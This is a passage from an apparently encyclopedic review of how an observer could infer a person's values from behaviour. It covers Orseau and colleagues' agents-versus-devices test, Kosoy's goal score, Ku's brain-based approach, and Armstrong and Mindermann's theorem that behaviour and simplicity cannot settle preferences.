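Joint inference takes a lot of computation because the observer has to solve the person's planning problem again for every hypothesis about what she wants, believes and gets wrong. Evans and colleagues divide each quantity into a grid and go through every combination. If the utilities of three restaurants, one belief, the strength of discounting and the noise can each take ten values, there are a million possible people, or two million if each can be naive or sophisticated. Baker and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that exact planning in partially observable worlds is intractable in general, although good approximations exist for some problems with millions of states, which is still far fewer than a human life has.

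Inference takes more computation when there are more possible goals. A gem puzzle has three, but people pursue an endless variety. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) criticises earlier Bayesian methods for considering only a finite set of goals or very simple goals, and has a robot infer short Python programs that describe what a demonstrator is trying to do. Other researchers save computation by not inferring explicit goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict many different agents, as a method that scales better but recovers no explicit reward function.

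The other drawback is that researchers have to list the possible errors. Each of the models above covers only one or two kinds. Evans and colleagues include false beliefs and temptation but not forgetting, and Zhu and colleagues include forgetting but not temptation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds drivers who attend to only part of the scene, and recovers the attentional biases of simulated drivers in real traffic scenes. But it assumes the drivers' rewards are known and leaves out every other bias. Researchers can try to learn the errors from data instead, but that requires its own assumptions, and a model with the wrong errors can do real harm.

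A longer list is not always better, either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* describes a game in which a player contributes little. The player may care little about others, plan only a short way ahead or discount future benefits, and one low contribution fits all three explanations. A researcher who left short planning and discounting off the list would confidently conclude that the player cares little about others. Including them makes the researcher less likely to be confidently wrong, but the researcher then needs more varied behaviour, or a stronger prior, to reach any conclusion about what the player wants.

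## The case for the agent model that explains most for its complexity

The more kinds of error a model allows, the more behaviour it fits. At the extreme, any behaviour fits the description that the person wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward is then 1 for as long as she keeps to her actual policy and 0 once she departs from it. A perfectly rational planner with this reward reproduces her whole policy, so nothing she does counts as a mistake. Under this description, the man with the swapped tins wanted to open the wrong tin, and the smoker wanted to have the cigarette at ten past four and to regret it at quarter past.

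A reward function that fits someone's behaviour perfectly may still describe their wants badly. We may be able to write it down only because we already know the behaviour, just as we can say Dennett's lectern "desires" to stay where it is only because we know it doesn't move. One remedy is to choose the explanation that accounts for the most behaviour relative to its complexity, and to treat whatever it leaves unexplained as error or noise.

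### From charity to compression

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means by his words. Lewis required the beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what he does. A Karl who wants to do exactly what he does would meet that requirement, so Lewis added a principle of charity, which says roughly that we should take Karl to believe and desire what we would have believed and desired in his place, with his evidence and upbringing. By this standard, Karl could have a taste for sweet coffee but not a basic desire to move his left hand four centimetres at 8.03, because an ordinary childhood can produce only the first.

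Lewis hoped that these constraints, with a few more about language, would leave essentially one answer. If somebody proved that two quite different accounts of Karl satisfied them all perfectly, he would have concluded that some constraints were still missing. That is closer to faith than to argument, and it gives a programmer nothing to implement. Charity also needs an interpreter who already has sensible desires to attribute to Karl, and a machine that must learn human values from scratch has none.

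Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offered something that a computer could at least approximately measure. Some data contain a pattern, Dennett argued, if there is a way of describing them that is shorter than listing them item by item. One illustration is a block of dots in black and white bars, with a share of the dots flipped at random. Suppose there are 900 dots, so that a full list takes 900 bits. Anyone who has noticed the bars can instead state the rule for them, which is short, and then list the exceptions. If a share q of the dots are wrong, the exceptions take about

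900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

bits. That comes to 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50% it is the full 900, and the bars no longer save anything.

If the bars stand for wants and the flipped dots for errors, the same test applies to wants. Ascribing wants to a person is worthwhile if stating them and listing her lapses takes fewer bits than listing everything she does. "She wants to do exactly what she does" fails because stating that want requires the entire list. The test may not identify a single best account, however. Dennett accepted that one observer may settle for a simple pattern with many exceptions where another sees a more complicated pattern with few. Two such accounts of someone's beliefs could differ substantially, and there might be no further fact to decide between them.

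### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They begin informally, with examples from Dennett. If we say that a stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Their example of a game-playing computer is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

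In their formal version, a *device* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is something we describe by the function that it optimises. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the devices under consideration, with each device d weighted by a prior w_d. Let M_g be the same average over goals. If the observer starts by thinking agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

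P(agent | behaviour) = ½M_g / (½M_g + ½M_d) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

This formula has no term for complexity, but the averaging still penalises it. The weights in each class must add up to 1, so each member of a very large class can have only a little weight.

Orseau and colleagues try this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on what kind of cell is in front of it and which way it last moved. This gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ different rulebooks. An agent wants one of the four balloons. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise. The observer doesn't know ε, so it averages over all possible values.

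The arithmetic is simple in the cleanest cases. If an agent makes T moves, and each is the only best move towards its balloon, the average over ε is

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)ᵀ dε = 1/(T + 1).

Orseau and colleagues report minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a gap of d between two numbers means odds of e^d to 1. On this scale, a flawless run of 25 moves costs at most ln 26 for the moves and ln 4 for naming the balloon, or about 4.6 in all. (Each step at which two moves are equally good adds another ln 2.) A device pays separately for every habit. If it meets one situation m times and always responds in the same way, that run of responses has probability 6/((m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)). A tight circle of 25 steps needs four habits, of which three come up six times and one comes up seven times. The total cost is 3 ln 84 + ln 120, or 18.08. (Orseau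 and colleagues print 18.01, but the posterior they give for this path agrees with 18.08.)

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Round in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by over 250 million to 1 |
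| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by at least 30 million to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another (switching allowed) | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by about 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 |
| The same path (switching not allowed) | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, by about 10¹² to 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The detour to the blue balloon is encouraging for modelling fallible people. The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, but the agent description was still clearly the better explanation, because a reactive rule would hardly ever reach a balloon that hard to get to.

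The random path shows that the posterior can strongly favour one explanation even when both are bad, because it compares them only with each other. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability gives a score of 100 ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower, and so better, than the score of either explanation. The posterior probability that the triangle is a device is still 0.92, although the device description explains nothing about the path.

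What I would call the most instructive case, if a reference work had a first person, is the change of goal.

 

The triangle heads for one balloon, but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues give the agent a chance of 1/(t + 1) of changing its goal at step t, which adds only a small penalty if the goal never changes. The agent description wins overwhelmingly with this allowance but loses to the device description without it. The path is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on what the observer thinks agents can do. An observer who thinks agents never change goals would classify a person who changes her mind as a device.

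The grid is also an easy test, because the experimenters specified four goals and one simple class of devices. In principle, the devices could include every computer program, each with a prior weight that halves for every extra bit of length. One of those programs would contain a planner and a goal, and would work out the best move and make it. This program would count as a device but behave exactly as the agent does. Describing an agent as a device would then take at most the planner's length in extra bits, however long the agent is observed.

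Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for their running time. This creates the opposite problem. The penalty covers a device's computation but not an agent's planning, so almost anything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalizing goals more heavily, for example by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The theory doesn't determine the factor of 2 in the exponent.

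### Scoring a goal by what it explains

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) separates the question of which goal a system is pursuing from the question of how far we can see it as pursuing any goal. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a score that bears on both. It belongs to a design for an AI system that would identify its user and infer that user's goals without a reward signal. For a system G and a candidate goal U, the score is

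g(G|U) − K(U), where g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well on U as G does].

The first term is large if hardly any random policy would achieve what G does. K(U) is the description length of the goal U. The probability that G has the goal U is proportional to 2 raised to the power of the score, so each extra point doubles the odds.

*Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. The explanation "Pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits her choices perfectly but contains a lot of information. "Pick red things" is simpler and more natural.

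To put numbers on this, suppose that the basket holds 16 kinds of item, of which 4 are red, and that Alice puts each item back before she picks again. She makes n picks, all red. A random policy manages that with probability (4/16)ⁿ, so g is 2n. If "pick red things" takes 5 bits to state, its score is

2n − 5.

A random policy reproduces her exact sequence with probability (1/16)ⁿ, so for the goal "pick this exact sequence" g is 4n. But that goal needs 4 bits to name each item, plus perhaps 2 more to say that it is a sequence. Its score is

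4n − (4n + 2) = −2,

no matter how long she goes on. After one pick, the exact sequence is ahead by −2 to −3. After two picks "red things" has overtaken it, and after four it leads by 3 to −2, or odds of 32 to 1. The goal that copies her behaviour gains nothing from more data, because every bit that it explains is a bit that somebody had to write into it.

Now suppose Alice can make mistakes, and that her 20 picks are 18 red things, a lime and a leek. About one random policy in 600 million picks at least 18 red things out of 20, so g is about 29.2 and "pick red things" still scores 24.2, compared with 35 for a perfect run. The goal "pick red things, except for a lime on the seventh pick and a leek on the thirteenth" explains everything she did, which raises g to 44, but the exceptions add about 16 bits of complexity to the original 5, so it scores 23. The simpler goal, which treats the lime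 and the leek as mistakes, scores only about one bit more, so the odds that the lime was a mistake are only slightly better than 2 to 1. The score is therefore good at finding the broad pattern in Alice's choices, but poor at distinguishing her mistakes from deliberate exceptions.

Favouring simplicity may also mean choosing a crude stand-in for a person's values over the values themselves. Suppose Alice wants ripe things, and in this basket the ripe things happen to be the red ones. If "ripe" takes 9 bits to define and "red" takes 5, simplicity favours "red" by 16 to 1, and more picks from the same basket will never change that. Picks from a new basket with a ripe green pear might. The same could happen with much more important values. Most people's behaviour promotes certain chemical states in human brains about as well as it promotes human happiness in the full sense, and the chemical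 states are probably easier to define. Soto is more hopeful, and suggests that a person's values will be simpler than those values mixed with her shortcomings and biases. That may well be true, but the values could still be more complex than a crude stand-in, which is the more dangerous alternative.

### When behaviour outruns the brain

The goal "pick this exact sequence" loses because its description grows with every pick. A shrewder version of the same goal avoids this. Alice's brain produced the sequence, so take the goal "act as this brain would", with a full description of the brain included. The description is long, but its length is fixed. Suppose it is 1,005 bits, absurdly short for a brain but convenient for the arithmetic. The goal scores

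4n − 1,005,

while "pick red things" scores 2n − 5. They are level at 500 picks, and from then on the brain wins. A real brain needs vastly more bits, which only postpones the result. Any goal that leaves the person some freedom (which red thing to take, say) gains fewer bits per action than a goal that leaves none, so with enough behaviour it must lose. We are then back at "she wants to do exactly what she does".

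The usual reply is to change what "a random policy" means. The calculation above draws policies uniformly, as if by rolling a 16-sided die for every pick. Suppose we instead draw computer programs, with shorter programs more likely. The chance of drawing a program that behaves exactly like Alice's brain is then at least about 2^(−1,005), because the brain's own description is one such program. So for the goal "act as this brain would", g can't rise much above 1,005. Subtracting the goal's 1,005 bits leaves a score near zero, whether after 500 picks or 500 million.

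This does keep the brain from scoring highest, but it also reduces the score for Alice's taste for red to near zero. "Always take a red thing" is a very short program too, so g for "pick red things" also stops growing after a few bits. A goal now scores well if it is much easier to state than to achieve. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a policy that beats strong players is far more complicated. This is closer to what we mean by agency, and it agrees with the verdict on the thermostat. It also means that the easy, habitual things people want may add almost nothing to the score.

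Even in chess, measuring complexity by program length alone causes a problem. A short program could play perfectly by searching through every possible game, though it would take impractically long to run. By this measure, perfect chess is barely more complex than the rules. Orseau and colleagues had the same problem with planners among their devices. Kosoy's early solution was to count computing time and memory as well as length. Time is counted logarithmically, so a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much complexity as writing out the n bits. Kosoy later concluded that a version that counts only length also makes sense, because it evaluates agents against all computable worlds at once, and no program can plan perfectly for that.

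Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives a fuller version that looks for a goal and a set of beliefs together and penalises the complexity of both. Kosoy suggests reading the resulting score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. A goal that merely rewards the policy for being that policy scores about zero. Kosoy therefore rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour and simplicity cannot determine what someone wants. Kosoy also points out that people often change an irrational habit when they learn of it, and takes this as evidence that the habit came from limited information, limited computation or noise rather than from what they wanted.

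The case still lacks a theorem showing that the winning goal is unique. Kosoy grants that there is no canonical way to give a rock a utility function, and expects the answer to become stable only as agency increases. Kosoy conjectured that any two goals that explain a perfect agent's behaviour must be nearly equivalent. According to a later note, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might hold.

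Kosoy also identifies a problem with helping people in this way. We can presumably infer an agent's goal exactly only if the agent is already perfect, and a perfect agent needs no help. For any other agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the helper gains by pursuing it more competently. Kosoy proposes giving the helper better information or faster computers than the person has, but whether the gain from these would outweigh the errors is an open question.

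### Looking inside the brain

While all these methods work from behaviour, June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project, introduced in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, starts from the brain. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The task is then to find the decision algorithm that a brain implements. This algorithm must mirror the brain's causal processes, compress its behaviour as well as possible, and be charitable in something like Lewis's sense.

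*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* sets out the conditions in more detail. There must be a translation f from brain states to states of the algorithm, such as having a certain belief or preference. Start from any brain state b. We can let the brain run for a moment and then translate the result, or translate first and then let the algorithm run, and both routes must arrive at the same decision:

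f(brain's next state after b) = algorithm's next state after f(b).

Among the algorithms that pass, Ku looks for one that greatly compresses the description of how the brain changes from state to state. It should have coherent probabilities and choose sensible means to its ends. Ku also wants it to be "ambitious", explaining as much of the brain as it can.

These conditions rule out a giant table that lists Alice's response to every basket. The table would match her behaviour, but her brain doesn't work by looking up responses in a table, so no good translation exists. The conditions also rule out a restatement of the brain's entire physics, which would translate perfectly but compress nothing.

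Looking inside the agent can also settle some questions that behaviour leaves almost undecided. Alice took the lime either by a slip or on a whim, and her picks alone favoured the slip by only one bit. Suppose the translation identifies a brain state that normally accompanies red things and leads her to take them. If that state was present when she took the lime, perhaps because the light was bad, she believed the lime was red. If it was absent, she took a lime she knew to be green.

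Ku takes a person's values to be those the person would arrive at by making better decisions by their own standards, including their standards for what to value and how to decide, and without unrelated "distortions", rather than whatever the algorithm currently prefers. A reader of the summary objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in someone's values that doesn't come from meeting their own higher-order standards. For example, if Alice comes to prefer a wine, the change counts toward her values if it happened because she compared several blind and thinks that is how one ought to judge wine, but not if it happened because she has seen the label a hundred times. A person's own standards therefore determine what is taste and what is bias, provided that people have such standards and that these are clear enough to find.

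Nobody can run any of this on a real brain. Ku wrote the theory as a computer program and says that only the exact measure of description length is strictly uncomputable, and that an approximation could replace it. The rest might still take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. The program is useful because it specifies precisely what a better-informed observer would look for. It also shows that the observer must trade off several virtues, since an algorithm can often explain more of the brain by being less simple or less rational.

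Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also look at a system's internal workings, but they don't choose a best description. Given a machine and a decision problem in which part of the world is hidden, they check whether the machine's internal states could serve as beliefs about the hidden part, and whether its actions would be optimal given those beliefs. If so, we can consistently interpret the machine as an agent, whether or not this helps us predict it.

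### One system, many agents

Consistency is a very weak requirement for an observer who sees only behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a system by how likely it is to produce each output after any history of inputs and outputs. They imagine surroundings for it, which need not resemble its real ones, and add a success signal that the system can't see. The imagined surroundings represent what the system believes, and the signal represents what it wants. If no other policy would make success at least once more likely in those surroundings, an observer may treat the system as having those beliefs and that goal.

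Every system has at least one such interpretation, because we can always take it to believe that nothing it does makes any difference. A stricter test, meant to exclude such trivial cases, requires the system's policy to be the only best one for its supposed goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that the systems which pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones, those with no randomness in their behaviour. The proof takes the system to believe that it cannot succeed if it ever departs from what it in fact does. This moves the trivial explanation that a system wants to do exactly what it does from its goals to its beliefs.

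Other interpretations are less contrived and still disagree. Suppose a first move succeeds nine times in ten, but the agent can't tell whether it has. Action A will bring a second success if the first move succeeded, but only action B can bring a first success if it failed. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, because A helps only when the agent already has what it wanted. One observer may say the agent is 90% sure it has succeeded and is covering the remaining chance. Another may say the agent is certain it has failed. Both predict the same action, but they disagree about whether the agent thinks it has succeeded. McGregor and colleagues show that the second way of assigning beliefs always works. After each step, we can update the agent's supposed beliefs by Bayes' rule as if it had learned that it has not yet succeeded, even when it has.

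The ambiguity is worse than in the classical theorems of decision theory, which derive probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Those theorems also allow more than one answer, but their answers differ only by fairly simple transformations, while the interpretations that McGregor and colleagues allow can be of very different kinds. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids much of this ambiguity by taking the person's surroundings as known, but an observer can't do that with someone whose beliefs about her surroundings may be false.

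Limits on memory also make it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. In the absent-minded driver problem, a man has to take the second exit to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he drives past both. If he turns off with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would see him turning off half the time and conclude that he doesn't mind which way he goes. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem to show that the only optimal policy for an agent without memory can be a random one. In their example, no assignment of goals and beliefs to the driver stays consistent under their updating rule.

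McGregor and colleagues say that their results call into question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour in the way that Orseau and colleagues attempt. This is a fair objection to looking for behaviour that only agents show. It has less force against the comparison of agents and devices, which assumes only that describing a device as an agent would explain too little for the description's complexity. But it does mean that the comparison depends entirely on the prior weights given to goals, beliefs and devices. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework has no such weights and so provides no way to judge which of the permitted interpretations is better or more natural. They doubt that it will ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does, and they suspect that this is because real agents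 have limited memory and computing power.

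## The case that behaviour and simplicity cannot settle what a person values

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" that removes every practical obstacle to inferring values. We have unlimited computation and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including sequences they will never encounter. The task is to use the table to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and very hard even for a person who makes simple choices in a toy world.

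More data can't help, because the table already predicts everything she does. Machine learning researchers normally prefer the more accurate model, but a perfectly accurate model of this woman would only imitate her, including putting salt in her coffee. The model of her mistakes is therefore "the main affair", in Christiano's phrase, because it determines which parts of her behaviour a machine should keep and which it should discard. We can't train that model for accuracy either, because two models can divide the same table differently into wants and mistakes and still predict it equally well.

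Simple models of error have so far been good enough for narrow tasks that people do nearly right, such as driving. Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. It isn't clear what a flawless human would do in those cases, and fully describing how people depart from rationality may be no easier than completely modelling human behaviour. A principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be something like "reproductive success", which is no use to anyone trying to help the woman.

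### One man's meals, explained four ways

A man eats whenever someone serves him food, whether he is hungry or full. If leaving the food always has a reward of 0, each of these four decompositions reproduces his behaviour exactly.

| What he wants | Reward for eating when hungry | Reward for eating when full | How his planner works | How to help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To eat | 1 | 1 | Picks the action with the highest reward | Serve him at every opportunity |
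| To eat only when hungry | 1 | −1 | Treats every meal as if he were hungry | Serve him when he is hungry and clear the table when he is full |
| Never to eat | −1 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Keep food away from him |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards are | Nothing we do helps or harms him |

We could not learn which row is right by watching him eat more meals. Asking him may not settle it either, because the complete policy already includes whatever he would answer, and we can treat that answer as one more thing he does under each decomposition. Almost everyone would dismiss the last two rows, but those rows fit the meals perfectly, so we must be dismissing them because of something we already believe about people. People could reasonably disagree about the first two rows. Of two friends who have seen the same dinners, one brings him a second pudding and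 the other hides it.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

The man's case is an instance of a general theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their work on Occam's razor, that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π meets this condition, which proves the theorem.

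Behaviour can still rule out combinations of planner and reward function. A man who eats at every meal can't both hate eating and plan well. But behaviour never rules out a reward function on its own, because some planner will always make it fit. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to Evans and colleagues' restaurant study, which found that Alice either chooses very noisily or is naive about temptation. On their reading, that finding narrows down the combination of planner and reward. The study could narrow down the reward itself only because it considered just six types of planner, none of which sought out the worst meal. They don't mean this as a criticism, since nobody can infer anything about wants without some such restriction.

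They also connect the theorem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Here the person's behaviour is what is, and the reward function describes what ought to be. To infer the reward function from the behaviour, we need an assumption about how wants influence actions.

Guessing wrong can do great harm, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by *regret*, the reward that a plan loses compared with the best available plan. Suppose the man will be hungry once and full once, and a helper decides when to serve him.

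| Helper's plan | Regret if he loves eating | Regret if he hates eating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Serve only when he is hungry | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Never serve | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The sum is the same for every plan because the two reward functions are exact opposites, so whatever a plan earns under one it loses under the other. Write V(π, R) for what plan π earns under reward R, and V\*(R) for the most that any plan could earn. Then

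[V\*(R) − V(π, R)] + [V\*(−R) + V(π, R)] = V\*(R) + V\*(−R),

and π has dropped out of the right-hand side. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half the total or more. By choosing the R that makes the total largest, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the worst-case regret of any plan is at least half the worst regret that any plan could possibly have. Observing the person first doesn't improve this bound, since every reward function remains compatible with what the helper saw.

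This result is about the worst case. A helper who thinks it very unlikely that anyone hates eating but eats anyway will expect to lose little by serving dinner. That expectation seems sensible, but it comes from a prior belief about people, and the theorem is about what behaviour can establish without one.

Even an observer who knows what type of planner a person is may not learn enough about what she values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who discount the future hyperbolically, like the diner who meant to walk past the doughnut shop. They show that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't determine enough about such a person's reward function to identify the best policy for her. Real observers also never have the complete table. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The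 Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how well an agent's behaviour in new surroundings can be predicted from its past behaviour, assuming that a model of the world guides its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would remain even if we could predict the agent perfectly.

### Why preferring simple explanations may not help

Results of this kind often matter little in practice. If every pattern were equally likely, nobody could learn anything from data, but simple patterns are more common, and a preference for them usually makes learning possible. One would expect the same preference to rule out the explanation that a man hates food and eats it only because he is extremely bad at acting on his values.

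Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. Three of the four explanations of the man's meals are examples of *degenerate decompositions*, which fit perfectly and tell us nothing sensible about what he wants. Anyone can construct the same three for any policy π:

- **A fixed habit.** The reward is always 0, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward is.
- **A greedy planner.** The reward R_π is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
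- **An anti-greedy planner.** The reward is −R_π, and the planner picks whichever action has the lowest immediate reward.

All three decompositions are easy to write given a program for π. The greedy planner is a single instruction, and R_π only has to run the program and check whether the action matches. So if the shortest program for π has K bits, each of the three has at most K + c bits, where c is a small constant. Every decomposition has at least K − c bits, because running its planner on its reward recovers π and takes at most another c bits of instructions. The three degenerate decompositions are therefore within 2c bits of the shortest possible. If K is a billion and c is a thousand, the difference is at most two parts in a million.

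Measuring complexity differently doesn't obviously help. If we also count running time, the fixed habit still does well, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner can be fast too if it can read the reward function's source code. It can then find the policy inside, run it once and output the result, instead of running it for every available action to find the one that earns a 1. Penalising only complex rewards leaves the fixed habit, which has the simplest possible reward, and penalising only complex planners leaves the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but somebody can get around this by using the fixed habit in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the other half.

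There is also a problem for anyone who does find the sensible decomposition (p, R). Define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then does what p would do. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the pair (−p, −R) fits just as well, and it costs only two minus signs. For the man who wants to eat only when hungry but ignores his fullness, the reversed version wants to eat only when full and keeps eating when hungry by mistake. A helper who believed it would serve him after every large meal and let him go hungry the rest of the time. We might hope that the two minus signs would at least count against the reversed version, but "pick the lowest" is as short an instruction as "pick the highest", and a table of harms is as easy to write as a table of benefits.

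### Proof and conjecture

These claims differ in how well they are established. The claim that any reward fits any policy and the bound on regret are both theorems, and neither involves simplicity.

The claim that the degenerate decompositions are nearly as short as possible is also a theorem, but only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable programming language. In such a language, a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward or wrapping up a policy as a fixed habit, take few bits. For the reversed decomposition, adding minus signs must also take few bits. Most familiar languages seem to qualify. But someone could design a language in which one symbol stands for "the way humans plan" and another for "what humans want", which would make the sensible decomposition exceptionally short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such languages exist, but whoever designed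 one would already have to know human psychology.

Neither theorem shows that the sensible decomposition is longer than the degenerate ones. The difference in length matters because, if each extra bit halves the prior probability, an explanation 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less likely. To show that a search for the simplest decomposition would go wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible decomposition to be longer, as well as the degenerate ones to be near the minimum length, and that further claim is a conjecture.

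They do give an argument for it. For any decomposition, we can calculate how far each action falls short of the best immediate reward:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max R(s, a), with the maximum taken over all actions a.

For the fixed habit and the greedy planner, B is 0 in every state, and for the anti-greedy planner it is −1 in every state. For the man who wants to eat only when hungry, B is 0 when he is hungry and −1 when he is full, so it contains information about when he goes wrong. For a whole human life, B would be enormously complicated, because it would reflect every bias and lapse, and every time someone sensibly gave up an immediate reward for a better one later. In the degenerate decompositions, B has none of this structure. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if describing B along with the policy takes noticeably more bits than describing the policy alone, then the sensible decomposition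 is longer than all three degenerate ones. They can't prove that this condition holds, and they say that a simple way of calculating B from the policy would undermine it.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, accepts that the degenerate decompositions are nearly as short as the shortest program for the policy π. But each of them contains a program for π, and he suggests that the shortest such program may consist of the person's real planner and real wants, with an instruction to run the planner on the wants. If so, each degenerate decomposition contains the sensible one and must be longer.

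Suppose the person's planner takes 900 bits, her wants take 100, and the instruction to run the planner on the wants takes 10. If this is the shortest program for her policy, K is 1,010. A degenerate decomposition needs that whole program plus perhaps 20 bits of wrapping, or 1,030 bits in total. The sensible decomposition needs only the planner and the wants, or 1,000 bits. It is 30 bits shorter, so the odds favour it by about a billion to one.

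Kokotajlo also disputes the inference that a description containing more information must take more bits. The program "print the first million digits of pi" contains a fact about circles that a bare list of those digits doesn't, yet it is far shorter than the list. Similarly, the sensible decomposition may contain information about a person's biases that her policy doesn't, and still be the shortest way to produce that policy.

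Many people believe that, with enough data and computing power, a search for the simplest combination of laws and initial conditions would find the true laws of physics. Kokotajlo objects that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would count just as much against this belief, and that few philosophers of science would give it up on those grounds. We explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, much as we explain behaviour by combining a planner with a reward, and this split has degenerate versions too. We could put the entire history into the "laws" and leave the initial conditions empty, or put it all into the initial conditions and have a "law" that only reads it out. Each version takes barely more bits than the history itself.

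Armstrong thinks the parallel with physics fails because physicists want predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes all the same predictions. (For example, angels might push every particle exactly where relativity predicts it will go.) No observation can change the relative probability of the two theories, but this doesn't matter in practice because either can be used to calculate an orbit. But two decompositions that predict the same behaviour can imply opposite actions for a helper. Kokotajlo replies that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, such as if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet, and that they need the right laws for this.

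 Kokotajlo's answer seems weak here, because a complete policy already covers situations that never arise.

Armstrong's other answer restates the conjecture. The sensible decomposition is enough to calculate both the policy and B, so it must be longer than the policy alone unless there is a simple route from the policy to B. Kokotajlo replies that this assumes what it is meant to prove. Armstrong takes the fact that nobody has found a simple route as evidence that there isn't one. This evidence is weak, because if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, a simple route does exist, which is to search for the shortest program that generates the policy and then read off its two parts. That method is short to describe, but nobody could ever carry it out, so we shouldn't expect anyone to have found B that way.

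Kokotajlo doesn't believe the hypothesis, and argues only that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't refuted it. Evolution had no reason to build a brain whose shortest description keeps wants and errors apart, so a better theory of the brain will probably describe many interacting parts, with no obvious line between a planner and a reward. People would then have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on, and the length of the program wouldn't settle the argument. This is probably the best reason to think that Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion is right, even though their conjecture remains unproved.

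### The preference stance

Armstrong draws a more general lesson from the theorems. On this view, a person's preferences are an interpretation that we adopt for a purpose, not a plain fact about the world. We adopt Dennett's intentional stance to predict behaviour. Armstrong proposes a *preference stance*, in which we treat someone as having preferences, and as pursuing them more or less badly, to find out which preferences to satisfy. The best interpretation for one purpose need not be the best for the other. Armstrong argues that an AI system could watch every video feed in the world, predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are always fully rational, and that this conclusion wouldn't be wrong.

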